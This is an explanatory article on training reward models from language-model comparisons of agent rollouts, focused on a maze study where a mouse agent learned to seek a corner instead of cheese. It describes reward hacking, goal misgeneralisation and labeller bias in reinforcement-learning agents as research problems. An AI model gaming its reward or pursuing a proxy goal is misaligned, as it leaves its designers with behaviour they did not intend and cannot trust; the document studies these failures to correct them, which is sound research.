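# Training a reward model on a language model's preferences between agent rollouts, and fine-tuning the agent on it

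## Background: learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself to collect more of it. In most work a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward. One alternative is to learn that rule from comparisons. A judge looks at two recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, a neural network learns to predict the judge's picks, and the agent trains with the network's output as its reward. The judge was originally a person, but since about 2022 it has often been a large language model.

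### Agents, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. The state is the current temperature, such as 65°F. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for picking an action. It gives each possible action a probability in each state, and in modern systems a neural network computes those probabilities. How fast the room warms or cools is part of the environment, which the thermostat doesn't control. At first the policy switches the heater at random, and the temperature varies widely. Over many attempts, the policy gradually learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because that collects more reward.

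A rollout is a recorded stretch of such behaviour, the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Suppose a mouse in a maze game gets 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese and nothing for anything else. With γ at 0.99, cheese at step 20 is worth about 8.2 points and cheese at step 60 about 5.5. The discount therefore makes the agent prefer short routes, even though the reward for reaching the cheese is the same on every route.

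The reward built into a task, the environment reward, can fail in several ways. It can be sparse, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn from until it reaches a reward by chance. Some tasks are especially sparse. In NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use as a test bed, one standard task gives 50 points for finding a character called the oracle, who lives more than five levels down, and nothing along the way. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to open a locked door. When it first comes across a key, it has no basis for treating the key as important, whereas a person would already know that keys matter.

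The reward can also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation often leads to reward hacking, where the agent scores well without doing what was intended. Some aims are hard to express as any formula, such as the "versatile" negotiating style that Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) wanted from a bargaining agent in *Reward Design with Language Models*. Fixing a reward by hand can also backfire. In *Beyond Human Preferences*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to cross a strip of lava through a single gap. One baseline added a penalty for failure equal to the number of steps the agent had used. Agents with hand-made rewards of this kind could end up worse than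 agents with the original sparse reward, probably because an agent that fails gets the smallest penalty by walking into the lava at once.

Finally, the reward can be ambiguous. Even if it is correct in every situation, the agent can learn a different goal if the training situations never distinguish that goal from the intended one. This is called goal misgeneralisation and is discussed below.

### Comparing instead of scoring

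A person can recognise a good backflip without being able to write a formula for one or steer a robot through one. But deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no person can watch it all and give rewards. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human scores (in a system called TAMER) and from preferences between trajectories (Akrour and colleagues, and Wilson and colleagues, both in 2012), but on small problems, often with hand-coded features.

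Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up, and later work still follows their training loop. The policy acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to collect more of the learned reward. The system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and a person marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model, a network, learns to score each step so that the preferred clips tend to have higher totals. These three processes run at the same time, so people compare clips of the policy's new behaviour and their choices keep updating the reward. Christiano and colleagues used A2C and TRPO in 2017. The later studies of game-playing agents mostly use PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

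Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. On the simulated robotics tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained on exact scores, even though both kinds of feedback came from a program with perfect knowledge of the task. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the scale of the rewards, which varied widely and made the scores hard to predict. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

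Humans gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight robotics tasks, with the environment reward hidden, the agent needed only 700 comparisons to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned most of the games to some degree, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

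### A language model as the labeller

Language models were first used as judges in place of humans in the training of chatbots. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model two answers to a harmful request and asked which better fitted a written principle, drawn from a list of around ten. They trained a reward model on these verdicts, mixed with human verdicts about helpfulness, and called the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels directly with human labels. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. The figure for the model trained on human labels was 73%, a difference within the noise. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of answers harmless with AI labels and 76% with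 human labels.

That parity does not automatically carry over to agents. Lambert points out that in chatbot training the prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and no next state follows. A mouse in a maze takes many steps, each changing what it can do next, and the labeller has to judge the whole sequence from a text or picture of it. Chatbot training also usually has no environment reward that could conflict with the learned one.

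Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. For agents, the language model's prior knowledge may matter more than this saving. A language model has learned from text that keys open doors, and its preferences can carry that knowledge to an agent that has never seen a door. The language model doesn't need to be able to play the game itself. Klissarov and colleagues build on the observation that evaluating is often easier than generating, and their language model never has to deal with the agent's individual moves.

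Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise largely averages out over thousands of labels, but if the labeller consistently favours, for instance, the option it sees second or rollouts that merely look tidy in text, the reward model can learn that bias as part of the task, and the agent then optimises for it. A statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers one option with the probability that an AI does, so everything downstream depends on how closely the two agree. The labeller can also distort the objective if it is overconfident or judging unfamiliar material.

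The earliest of these studies on game-playing agents did not use comparisons. Kwon and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text description of an episode and of what the user wanted, asked whether the episode met the user's wishes, and turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, one example with a short explanation was enough to convey a user's preference, such as refusing any offer under 30%. Without the explanation, labelling accuracy fell by an average of about 32%. Most of the games in the study lasted only one step, but the researchers still had to query GPT-3 in batches and store its answers to save resources.

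Querying a language model at every step is too slow for an agent that trains for tens of millions of steps. Instead, the language model can label comparisons in advance, and a small reward model trained on those labels can supply the reward. Lee and colleagues found that direct scoring worked as well as a reward model or better for text, so the reason to use a reward model in games is speed more than quality. Motif, in September 2023, applied the comparison method to NetHack, with a language model choosing between short messages from the game. In January, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) used GPT-4 to compare whole rollouts of a mouse in a maze. Shen and colleagues followed in June, using text summaries of rollouts in simple grid worlds.

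### Three jobs for a learned reward

These studies use the same pipeline for different purposes. In some, the learned reward stands in for an environment reward that does not exist. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips without a hand-written reward for backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Shen and colleagues added one sentence to the labeller's prompt, asking that the agent drop its key exactly three times before it opened the door, and the agent learned to come close to that. In such cases, success means that the behaviour matches what someone asked for. To measure it, either people watch and judge the behaviour, or researchers hide a known reward from the agent and check how much of it the agent recovers.

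A learned reward can also help an agent learn faster when the environment's own reward is sparse. In the driving game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by accident, so it learns slowly from the game's reward. Human labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons outperformed one trained on the game score with the same family of algorithm. Shen and colleagues report a similar gain with a language model. On a task where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, training settled after roughly 50,000 steps with the learned reward and took more than twice as many with the original. However, their reward model took only three inputs: whether the agent succeeded, how many steps it used and how often it dropped the key. Success and step count already determine the environment reward in that task. The agent probably learned faster mainly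 because the reward at the end of each episode was better graded, and less because of the language model's knowledge of doors. The measures of success for this project are the environment reward and the time the agent needs to reach a given level of it.

The remaining use of a learned reward is to correct an environment reward that misleads the agent, as in the maze study. The agent in that study already earned the maximum score in training, so the score could not rise any further, and the test had to use mazes unlike the training ones.

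A reward model that copied the environment reward perfectly would be a complete success as a stand-in for a hidden reward, but it would not help with a sparse reward, because the copy would be just as sparse. It would also fail as a correction, because an agent that resumes training in the same mazes on the same reward has no reason to change. When the two rewards disagree, the environment reward is right and should ultimately take precedence if the aim is to speed up training, whereas the labeller is supposed to be right if the aim is to correct the environment reward. The training code can be identical in both cases, so the designer has to decide beforehand which reward to trust.

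### Goal misgeneralisation

The maze study was meant to correct a fault that Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They altered the maze game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and trained an agent until it reached the cheese reliably. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent navigated the new mazes competently but went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

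In their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent gets a low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′, from the one it trained on, R. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. The failure requires a training environment varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not later. Neither condition guarantees the failure, because much depends on whether the network can learn a simple proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", more easily than the intended one.

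An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In every training maze, the cheese is in the corner. A policy that heads for the corner and one that heads for the cheese therefore arrive at the same step and earn the same 10 points, with the same discount, so no update can favour one over the other. An agent can also learn a proxy that matches the intended goal imperfectly during training. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it where keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned no reward.

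In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this failure from incompetence. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that took the wrong order, it followed just as skilfully and accumulated negative reward. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability rather than of goal. The paper adds to the definition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would be enough to make it do the task. "Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the network has desires. The capability requirement also explains why further training on a learned reward is a plausible remedy, since the agent already has the skill and only has to redirect it.

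A wrongly written reward is a different fault, and we can distinguish the two by checking the environment reward the agent gets in the new situation. If the agent behaves badly and gets a high reward, the reward is wrong. If it behaves badly and gets a low reward, as with a mouse in an empty corner, the reward was right and the agent learned something else from it.

The usual fix for the second fault is more varied training. Langosco and colleagues studied a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. They found that placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Designers who can vary training this way have little need for a language model. Nait El Barj and Sautory therefore assume that designers cannot, either because the training environment is fixed or because no reward is available in the more varied one.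 This assumption is narrow because someone must still be able to put the agent into the new mazes and record what it does there.

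## The whole procedure in one maze experiment

Nait El Barj and Sautory used the mouse that runs to an empty corner as a test case with a known fault. Their study is small, but it includes every step of the procedure. The results vary with the layout of the training mazes, which helps to explain what a learned reward can and can't change.

### Recording the agent

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of simple video games that OpenAI built to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The maze game generates mazes at random and awards 10 points only when the agent reaches the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner during training, but it could be anywhere at test time. They repeated the experiment with regions of size 1 to 10, where size 1 means the cheese is always in the corner itself.

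For each size they trained two agents for 75 million steps. The base agent trained on the environment reward throughout. They paused the other agent after 50 million steps and took 300 rollouts from its training mazes. They gave these as text to GPT-4 Turbo, the study's labeller. They wrote each maze as a grid of numbers (1 for a wall, 0 for open path, 2 for the mouse's starting square, 10 for the cheese) and each path as a list of coordinates. In the prompt, they explained that the mouse was doing well in training and asked in what other settings it might fail.

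In 80% of queries, the answer pointed out that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location. But the sample answer in the paper's appendix lists eight possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheeses. The researchers followed up only the one about location, which they knew to pick because they had built that fault into the mazes. A designer who didn't know the fault would have had to investigate the whole list.

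The researchers then generated mazes with the cheese in random places, ran the paused agent in them and recorded 158 rollouts. They used these mazes only to collect rollouts for comparison, not to train the agent. The 158 rollouts form 12,403 possible pairs, but the researchers kept only the 1,800 pairs whose mazes had the same dimensions, so that maze size could not influence the language model's choice.

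### What GPT-4 Turbo could judge

The labelling prompt told GPT-4 Turbo the intended goal, which was for the mouse to get to the cheese and to be able to do so in other kinds of maze. GPT-4 Turbo therefore had to read two grids and two paths and pick the rollout that better served this goal, but it didn't have to work out what the designers wanted.

The language model was better at judging paths than at finding them. The researchers gave it 100 mazes, each with a path, and it correctly identified whether the path reached the cheese in 77% of them. Half of the paths did. When they asked it to solve 50 mazes itself, it solved 10%, all of which needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory conclude that a language model can supervise an agent at a task it can't do itself. The comparison supports that, but guessing would have scored 50% on the first test, which only requires finding the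 cheese's coordinates in the grid and looking for them in the path. A 23% error rate is high for such a simple check. With 100 examples, the 77% also has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

The order of the rollouts also affected GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. It preferred the rollout shown second 56% of the time and the one shown first 43% of the time, with 1% ties. The researchers therefore asked about every pair twice, swapping the order, and averaged the two verdicts. A pair got a clear preference label if both verdicts were for the same rollout, and a fifty-fifty label, the same as for a tie, if they contradicted each other.

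Nait El Barj and Sautory don't report how many pairs produced contradictory verdicts, but their figures imply at least roughly 13%, assuming the 56% and 43% cover the queries in both orders. If GPT-4 Turbo prefers the same rollout both times, that rollout is in first place once and in second place once, so the pair adds equally to both percentages. The 13-point gap must therefore come from pairs where GPT-4 Turbo picked whichever rollout was in second place both times. The true share of contradictory verdicts could be higher, because pairs where it picked whichever rollout was in first place both times would reduce the gap.

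### The reward model and its errors

The reward model is a convolutional network, a kind commonly used for images, with eight convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones. The researchers trained it much as Christiano and colleagues trained theirs. They cut every rollout to at most 50 steps, by which point the mouse had reached the cheese in 46% of them. They trained on 1,412 pairs from 142 of the 158 mazes and validated the model on the remaining 388 pairs, from the other 16 mazes.

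In the table below, precision is the share of the network's predictions of each kind that matched the label. Recall is the share of labels of each kind that the network predicted correctly.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| First rollout better | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Tie or contradictory verdicts | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Second rollout better | 0.97 | 0.53 |

There were also two intermediate labels, for pairs with one tie and one clear verdict. Each made up only 0.8% of the pairs, and the network got none of them right.

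The network missed almost half of the clear preferences, but when it predicted one it was nearly always right. Nait El Barj and Sautory regard this tendency to predict too few preferences as useful because it filters out noise in the labels. The validation pairs were easier than they look, because each needed only one rollout from a held-out maze. The sixteen held-out mazes can form at most 120 pairs among themselves, so at least 268 of the 388 pairs included a rollout that the network had already trained on. The table also measures agreement with GPT-4 Turbo, so a network that copied the labeller's mistakes would score well.

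The table gives an upper limit on the contradictory verdicts as well. Let *t* be the share of pairs with a fifty-fifty label. The network recovered 80% of these, and they made up 39% of its tie predictions, so it predicted a tie for 0.80*t*/0.39, or about 2.05*t*, of all pairs. Clear preferences made up 0.984 − *t* of the pairs. By the same calculation, the network predicted a clear preference for about 0.55 times that share. Its predictions can't add up to more than 100%:

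$$2.05\,t + 0.55\,(0.984 - t) \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \le 0.31$$

GPT-4 Turbo declared a tie in only 1% of its verdicts, so very few of these labels can have been real ties. If the validation pairs resemble the rest, the order of presentation decided the verdict in roughly 13% to 31% of pairs.

GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts can be consistent without being informative. If 46% of rollouts reached the cheese, about half of all pairs contained either two successes or two failures. At most 31% of pairs received contradictory verdicts, so in at least a sixth of pairs GPT-4 Turbo consistently preferred one of two rollouts with the same outcome. There may have been a good reason for the preference, such as a shorter route or ending closer to the cheese, but it may also have been based on something irrelevant, which the reward model would learn just as readily.

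### Results by the size of the cheese region

The researchers then resumed PPO in the original training mazes for the last 25 million steps. The agent's reward at each step was

$$R' = \lambda\,\hat r + (1-\lambda)\,R$$

where r̂ is the learned reward, R is the environment reward and λ is the mixing weight. They tried the learned reward alone (λ = 1) and a mixture (λ = 0.5).

With the learned reward alone, the agent still earned the full 10 points in the training mazes at every region size. In the test mazes, it did better than the base agent at sizes 2 to 7 and at size 9, with the largest gain at size 4. It did about as well as the base agent at sizes 1, 8 and 10.

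The mixture gave no gain over the environment reward below size 4. At sizes 2 and 3, the learned reward therefore improved the agent only when used alone. Nait El Barj and Sautory suggest that the learned reward's penalties for going to the wrong place were rare and mild, so the 10 points for cheese outweighed them. At larger sizes, they say, the learned reward drove the agent's behaviour even in the mixture. A weight of 0.5 gives the two rewards equal influence only if they are on similar scales, which the formula does not ensure.

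### Why the correction fails when the cheese never moves

PPO learns only from the steps the agent takes. When training resumes at size 1, every maze has its cheese in the corner. Suppose the reward model has learned perfectly from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, and gives a high reward for reaching the cheese and a heavy penalty for standing in an empty corner. The agent never finds an empty corner in these mazes, so it never receives the penalty. The cheese-seeking and corner-seeking policies take the same steps and so get the same total reward, as they do with the environment reward.

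Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal version of this condition. They call a particular maze with a particular cheese position a level. For a true goal R and a proxy goal R̃, a level θ is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

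Here V is the expected return of policy π in that level. Training in such levels never gives a signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. The definition concerns a true reward, but the reasoning also covers a reward model that has learned the true goal perfectly. An imperfect reward model could still change the agent's behaviour at size 1, for instance by giving partial credit along the way, and this might happen to affect its behaviour elsewhere. But nothing in the training would favour the cheese over the corner.

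With larger regions, the learned reward can distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. If size 4 means a square four cells wide, and we ignore walls, the cheese is in the exact corner in only about one maze in 16, so a mouse that always runs to the corner first will often find no cheese there. The environment reward also distinguishes the two goals in these mazes, since it is zero until the mouse finds the cheese, so it is less obvious why the learned reward should add anything.

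A likely reason is that the environment reward barely penalises a detour. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, ten extra steps through the corner reduce the mouse's 10-point reward by only about 0.1. Running to the corner and then searching nearby therefore earns almost as much reward as going straight to the cheese. A learned reward that penalises each step in the wrong direction could make the difference much larger. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute their gains to a learned penalty for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, but they don't report the reward model's output in such states.

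The learned reward has less to correct when the region is very large. Langosco and colleagues varied the region from size 1 to 16 and found that test performance improved as the region grew, though the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The learned reward should therefore help most at intermediate sizes, consistent with the peak at size 4, because at those sizes the training mazes separate the two goals but the agent has not yet learned the right one.

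An uncorrected agent does not always ignore the cheese and go to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with the cheese in the top right 5×5 squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close by, and three measures of distance were enough to predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy. These results complicate Nait El Barj and Sautory's claim that the agent always learns a location rather than a feature such as the cheese.

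The researchers also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through tracked the position of the cheese. When they raised a single activation in one of these channels, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. An agent like this already has internal mechanisms for seeking cheese, so further training only has to increase their influence on its choices. Training could therefore plausibly correct the agent at intermediate sizes, but the base agent may already do quite well there, which would leave less room for improvement.

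### Other explanations for the gains

A single chart shows the main results as average reward over the last 1.5 million steps of training. There is no mention of repeated runs or error bars in the text. A gain at sizes 7 and 9 but not at 8 looks like random variation between runs. Still, the learned reward alone never did worse than the environment reward. If each of the seven differences had been equally likely to go either way, the chance that all seven would be gains was 1 in 128. Switching to the learned reward probably had an effect, but that doesn't show that the agent learned to care about cheese.

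The mouse may just have explored more. A Procgen maze episode lasts up to 500 steps, and in the small, simplified mazes of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), even an agent that moved at random usually reached a goal object in time. In the maze study's average reward, the mouse gets 10 points for arriving, no matter how long it takes. A mouse that wandered more could therefore keep its perfect training score and improve its test score without changing its goal. Nait El Barj and Sautory themselves list more exploration among the method's effects. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin in their platform game would hit it by accident, and a similar baseline would have helped here.

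Two further controls would have taken little extra work. The game program can check whether the mouse reached the cheese, so the researchers could have fitted a second reward model to correct labels. The difference between the two agents would have shown how much GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes hurt performance. They could also have fitted a reward model to random labels. If an agent trained on random labels had also improved at size 4, the gain would have come from the change of reward rather than from any information about the task in GPT-4 Turbo's labels.

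Another problem is that each pair shows the same policy in two different mazes. A mouse that tends to run to the upper right will succeed mostly when the cheese is there or on the way, so the winning rollouts will tend to come from mazes with cheese in the upper right. A network given the whole maze could predict many of the verdicts from the cheese's position alone. Its output would then hardly change during an episode, so as a reward it would teach the agent very little. Comparing two different routes through the same maze would rule out this shortcut. The study's gains suggest that the reward model learned more than the shortcut, but we can't determine how much more from the validation scores.

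The paper also leaves some details unclear. It mentions only one set of 158 rollouts, although the paused agents had trained on ten different region sizes and would have made different mistakes. The main text gives both agents 75 million steps, but the appendix lists 50 million and plots the base agent only up to that point. The appendix may describe only the first phase. If the base agent did stop at 50 million steps, some of the gain could be due to the other agent's extra training.

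### Changing the mazes instead

The usual fix is to add training mazes that separate the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how to find and use such mazes when they are rare. Their method is based on regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is somewhere else. In minimax-regret training, an automated adversary searches for the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains on those. As long as the agent runs to the corner wherever the cheese is, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

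Ordinary training maximises average return, and rare levels hardly affect an average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of the mazes are distinguishing, ignoring the cheese in all of them lowers the average by at most 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall in return allowed in training, a policy that pursues the proxy can count as near-optimal. They also prove that a policy within a given margin of the minimax-regret optimum is within the same margin of the best possible return under any mix of the available levels.

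They tested this in their own maze game, with the cheese usually in the top left corner and eight training runs per setting. Ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. With all the regret-based methods, mice learned to seek the cheese when that share was 1%, and with some methods when it was lower. In a variant closer to Nait El Barj and Sautory's, the cheese was always either in the corner or within a patch around it. Ordinary training did badly at every patch size, while the regret-based methods sometimes learned the right goal.

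In a more complex game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved, and an agent rarely gets a high return by luck in that game. When the training mazes included no distinguishing levels, regret-based training worked only if the adversary could create them by moving the cheese.

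The evidence that minimax-regret training corrects the corner-seeking mouse is much stronger than the evidence that the language model's labels do. But designers can use minimax-regret training only if they are allowed to train the agent in the distinguishing mazes and have a reliable reward there. Nait El Barj and Sautory assume that designers lack one or the other. This restriction was artificial in their own experiment, because the game gives 10 points for cheese wherever it is, and they could already run the agent in the changed mazes.

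If the new mazes lack only a reward, the reward model can provide one. The researchers could have resumed training in the mazes with moved cheese, using the learned reward, but they did not try this. The agent would then have visited the states where the two goals differ, so the correction could have worked even at size 1. The risk is that the agent would depend entirely on the reward model in those mazes, with no environment reward to expose the reward model's mistakes. Training in the original mazes makes more sense when designers can record the agent in new situations but can't train it there.

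### What the first phase of training leaves behind

Even with the right mazes and the right reward, the agent starts the second phase with habits from the first. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such habits carry over. They used PPO to train agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes, in one or two stages of 3 million steps each. In the two-stage runs, most agents had to find a different object in the second stage. The researchers then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first, for 276 pairs of objects.

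The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of unseen pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. After the second stage, agents still had some preference for features they had learned to seek in the first, even when those features were no longer part of the goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned much less about what was new in the second goal.

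Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights, adjusted for how salient each feature is to the network. Training on an object raises the weights of its features until the object's value reaches a fixed target. The weights of more salient features rise faster.

To apply this to the mouse with made-up numbers, suppose the target value is 1 and the corner is three times as salient as the cheese. A feature's share of the value grows with the square of its salience, so after training with the cheese in the corner, the corner is worth 0.9 and the cheese 0.1. If training resumes in the same mazes, nothing changes because the total is already 1. If it resumes with the cheese elsewhere and rewards only reaching the cheese, the cheese rises to 1 but the corner stays at 0.9. Lowering the corner's value requires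 training in which going there counts against the agent. A learned reward that penalises the empty corner could do this directly, if the agent visits it.

This is an extrapolation, because Brown and Young studied colours and shapes, not positions. They also used only one network design and one run per training sequence. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so the order of training probably matters less than its content. Still, their results are a reason to correct the agent early, before the corner has gained much value. Nait El Barj and Sautory paused their agent two-thirds of the way through training and report no results for an earlier pause.

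## Choosing which rollouts to compare

Before GPT-4 Turbo compared any maze rollouts, Nait El Barj and Sautory chose where to record the agent, how much of each rollout to keep and which rollouts to pair. Such choices limit what a reward model can learn, however good the labeller is.

### Where the rollouts come from

A reward model predicts a preference from the difference between two rollouts' total scores, so anything both rollouts contain in equal amounts cancels out. Suppose the mouse runs to an empty corner in every recorded rollout. The reward model can still learn to score a rollout higher if the mouse ends nearer the cheese, because the labeller can prefer that rollout. But the mouse never reaches the cheese, so the labels don't determine what reward it should get for doing so. The reward model will still output a number for reaching the cheese, and PPO will train the agent on that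 number. If the labeller instead calls all these failures ties, the simplest way to fit the labels is to score everything the same, which gives the agent no signal to learn from.

The most obvious source of rollouts is the agent's current policy, since its habits are the ones to correct. But a skilled agent's rollouts may be too similar. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate human players of the video game Bleeding Edge, where each player starts at one of four points and runs to one of three jump pads. Fine-tuning on 300 good examples raised the share of runs that reached any pad from 56% to 89%, but it narrowed the agent's routes. Of the runs that reached the right-hand pad, only 1% started on the right, and 84% came from a single starting point on the left.

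When the researchers then used a learned reward to steer the agent to the right-hand pad, it got there only about 40% of the time after a day of training, though the same method had worked reliably for the left-hand pad. Reward models that saw only a random projection of the images predicted preferences about the right-hand pad with 20% accuracy when trained on many comparisons. Jelley and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to favour short runs from the common starting point. That can't be the whole explanation, because the test runs came from the same agent and the shortcut should have worked on them too. Reward models that used the agent's own internal features did not have this problem.

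Less polished agents can supply more variety. Jelley and colleagues found that the agent from before fine-tuning could be steered to either pad more evenly, though more slowly and with less final success. But an untrained agent is too erratic to be useful. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, that random behaviour covers few states and gives the judge little to compare. The PEBBLE algorithm, which they tested, therefore starts by rewarding the agent for visiting varied states. It also draws comparisons from past experience, including the behaviour of earlier versions of the policy. Those earlier versions made mistakes that the current agent no longer makes, so the reward model can learn to score them badly in case the agent drifts back to them. But early behaviour isn't enough by itself. When Christiano and colleagues collected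 comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward.

Some researchers take rollouts from an existing dataset instead of running the agent. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, took segments from 2,500 existing recordings of a simulated robot arm, about half of them successful. Motif's labels for NetHack also came from a dataset collected beforehand. Such a dataset can include many successes and failures to compare, but it has no information about states its collectors never visited, which the agent may well reach during training.

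When the cheese is always in the corner, neither the preference labels nor the environment reward can distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, so the comparisons have to include rollouts from altered mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

### How much of a rollout to compare

The labeller can compare whole episodes, shorter segments or single observations. Longer recordings are easier to judge. In a maze where the goal is to reach some cheese, for example, the labeller can judge a whole path by checking where it ends. To judge a single step, the labeller has to identify the route to the cheese, which GPT-4 Turbo rarely did.

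Human judges also need context. Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while to understand what was happening in a very short clip, but that for longer clips, the time needed grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers used the shortest clips in this proportional range, which were one or two seconds long. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With single frames, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results on the robotics tasks.

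*SP3O* (2026), which trains a policy directly on preferences between segments, describes this trade-off mathematically. If the judge can look at N steps in total and each segment has L steps, there are

$$\frac{N}{2L}$$

pairs to compare. With 10,000 steps, that is 5,000 pairs of single steps or 100 pairs of 50-step segments. When segments are very short, the judge has to guess how promising the final position is, and more labels don't remove the error in those guesses. When segments are long, this error matters less, but there are fewer pairs and the estimates become noisier. The best length lies somewhere in between.

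Longer segments also make it harder to assign credit to individual steps. A verdict on two 50-step segments gives one answer about the difference between two sums of 50 numbers, so the reward model needs many verdicts to learn which steps mattered. But when *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested segments of 1 to 20 steps on artificial preferences, longer segments improved performance in most conditions, by amounts ranging from minor to large, probably because each comparison covered a more varied combination of events. With 300 queries per judge, *LEMUR* (2026) also did somewhat better with segments of 35 or 50 steps than with single steps, though single steps still worked.

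A model that scores whole segments accurately may still score individual steps poorly. *PAWS* (2026) describes a network trained on 500 preferences between 64-step segments to estimate how much better each action was than the policy's usual behaviour. The policy's success rate fell each time the researchers shortened the segments used to update it. The average correlation between the resulting policies' rankings of actions and an expert's was 0.22 with segment updates and 0.05 with single-step updates. PPO may be less sensitive to this problem because it evaluates an action using all the rewards that follow it, so a reward that arrives a few steps early or late makes little difference.

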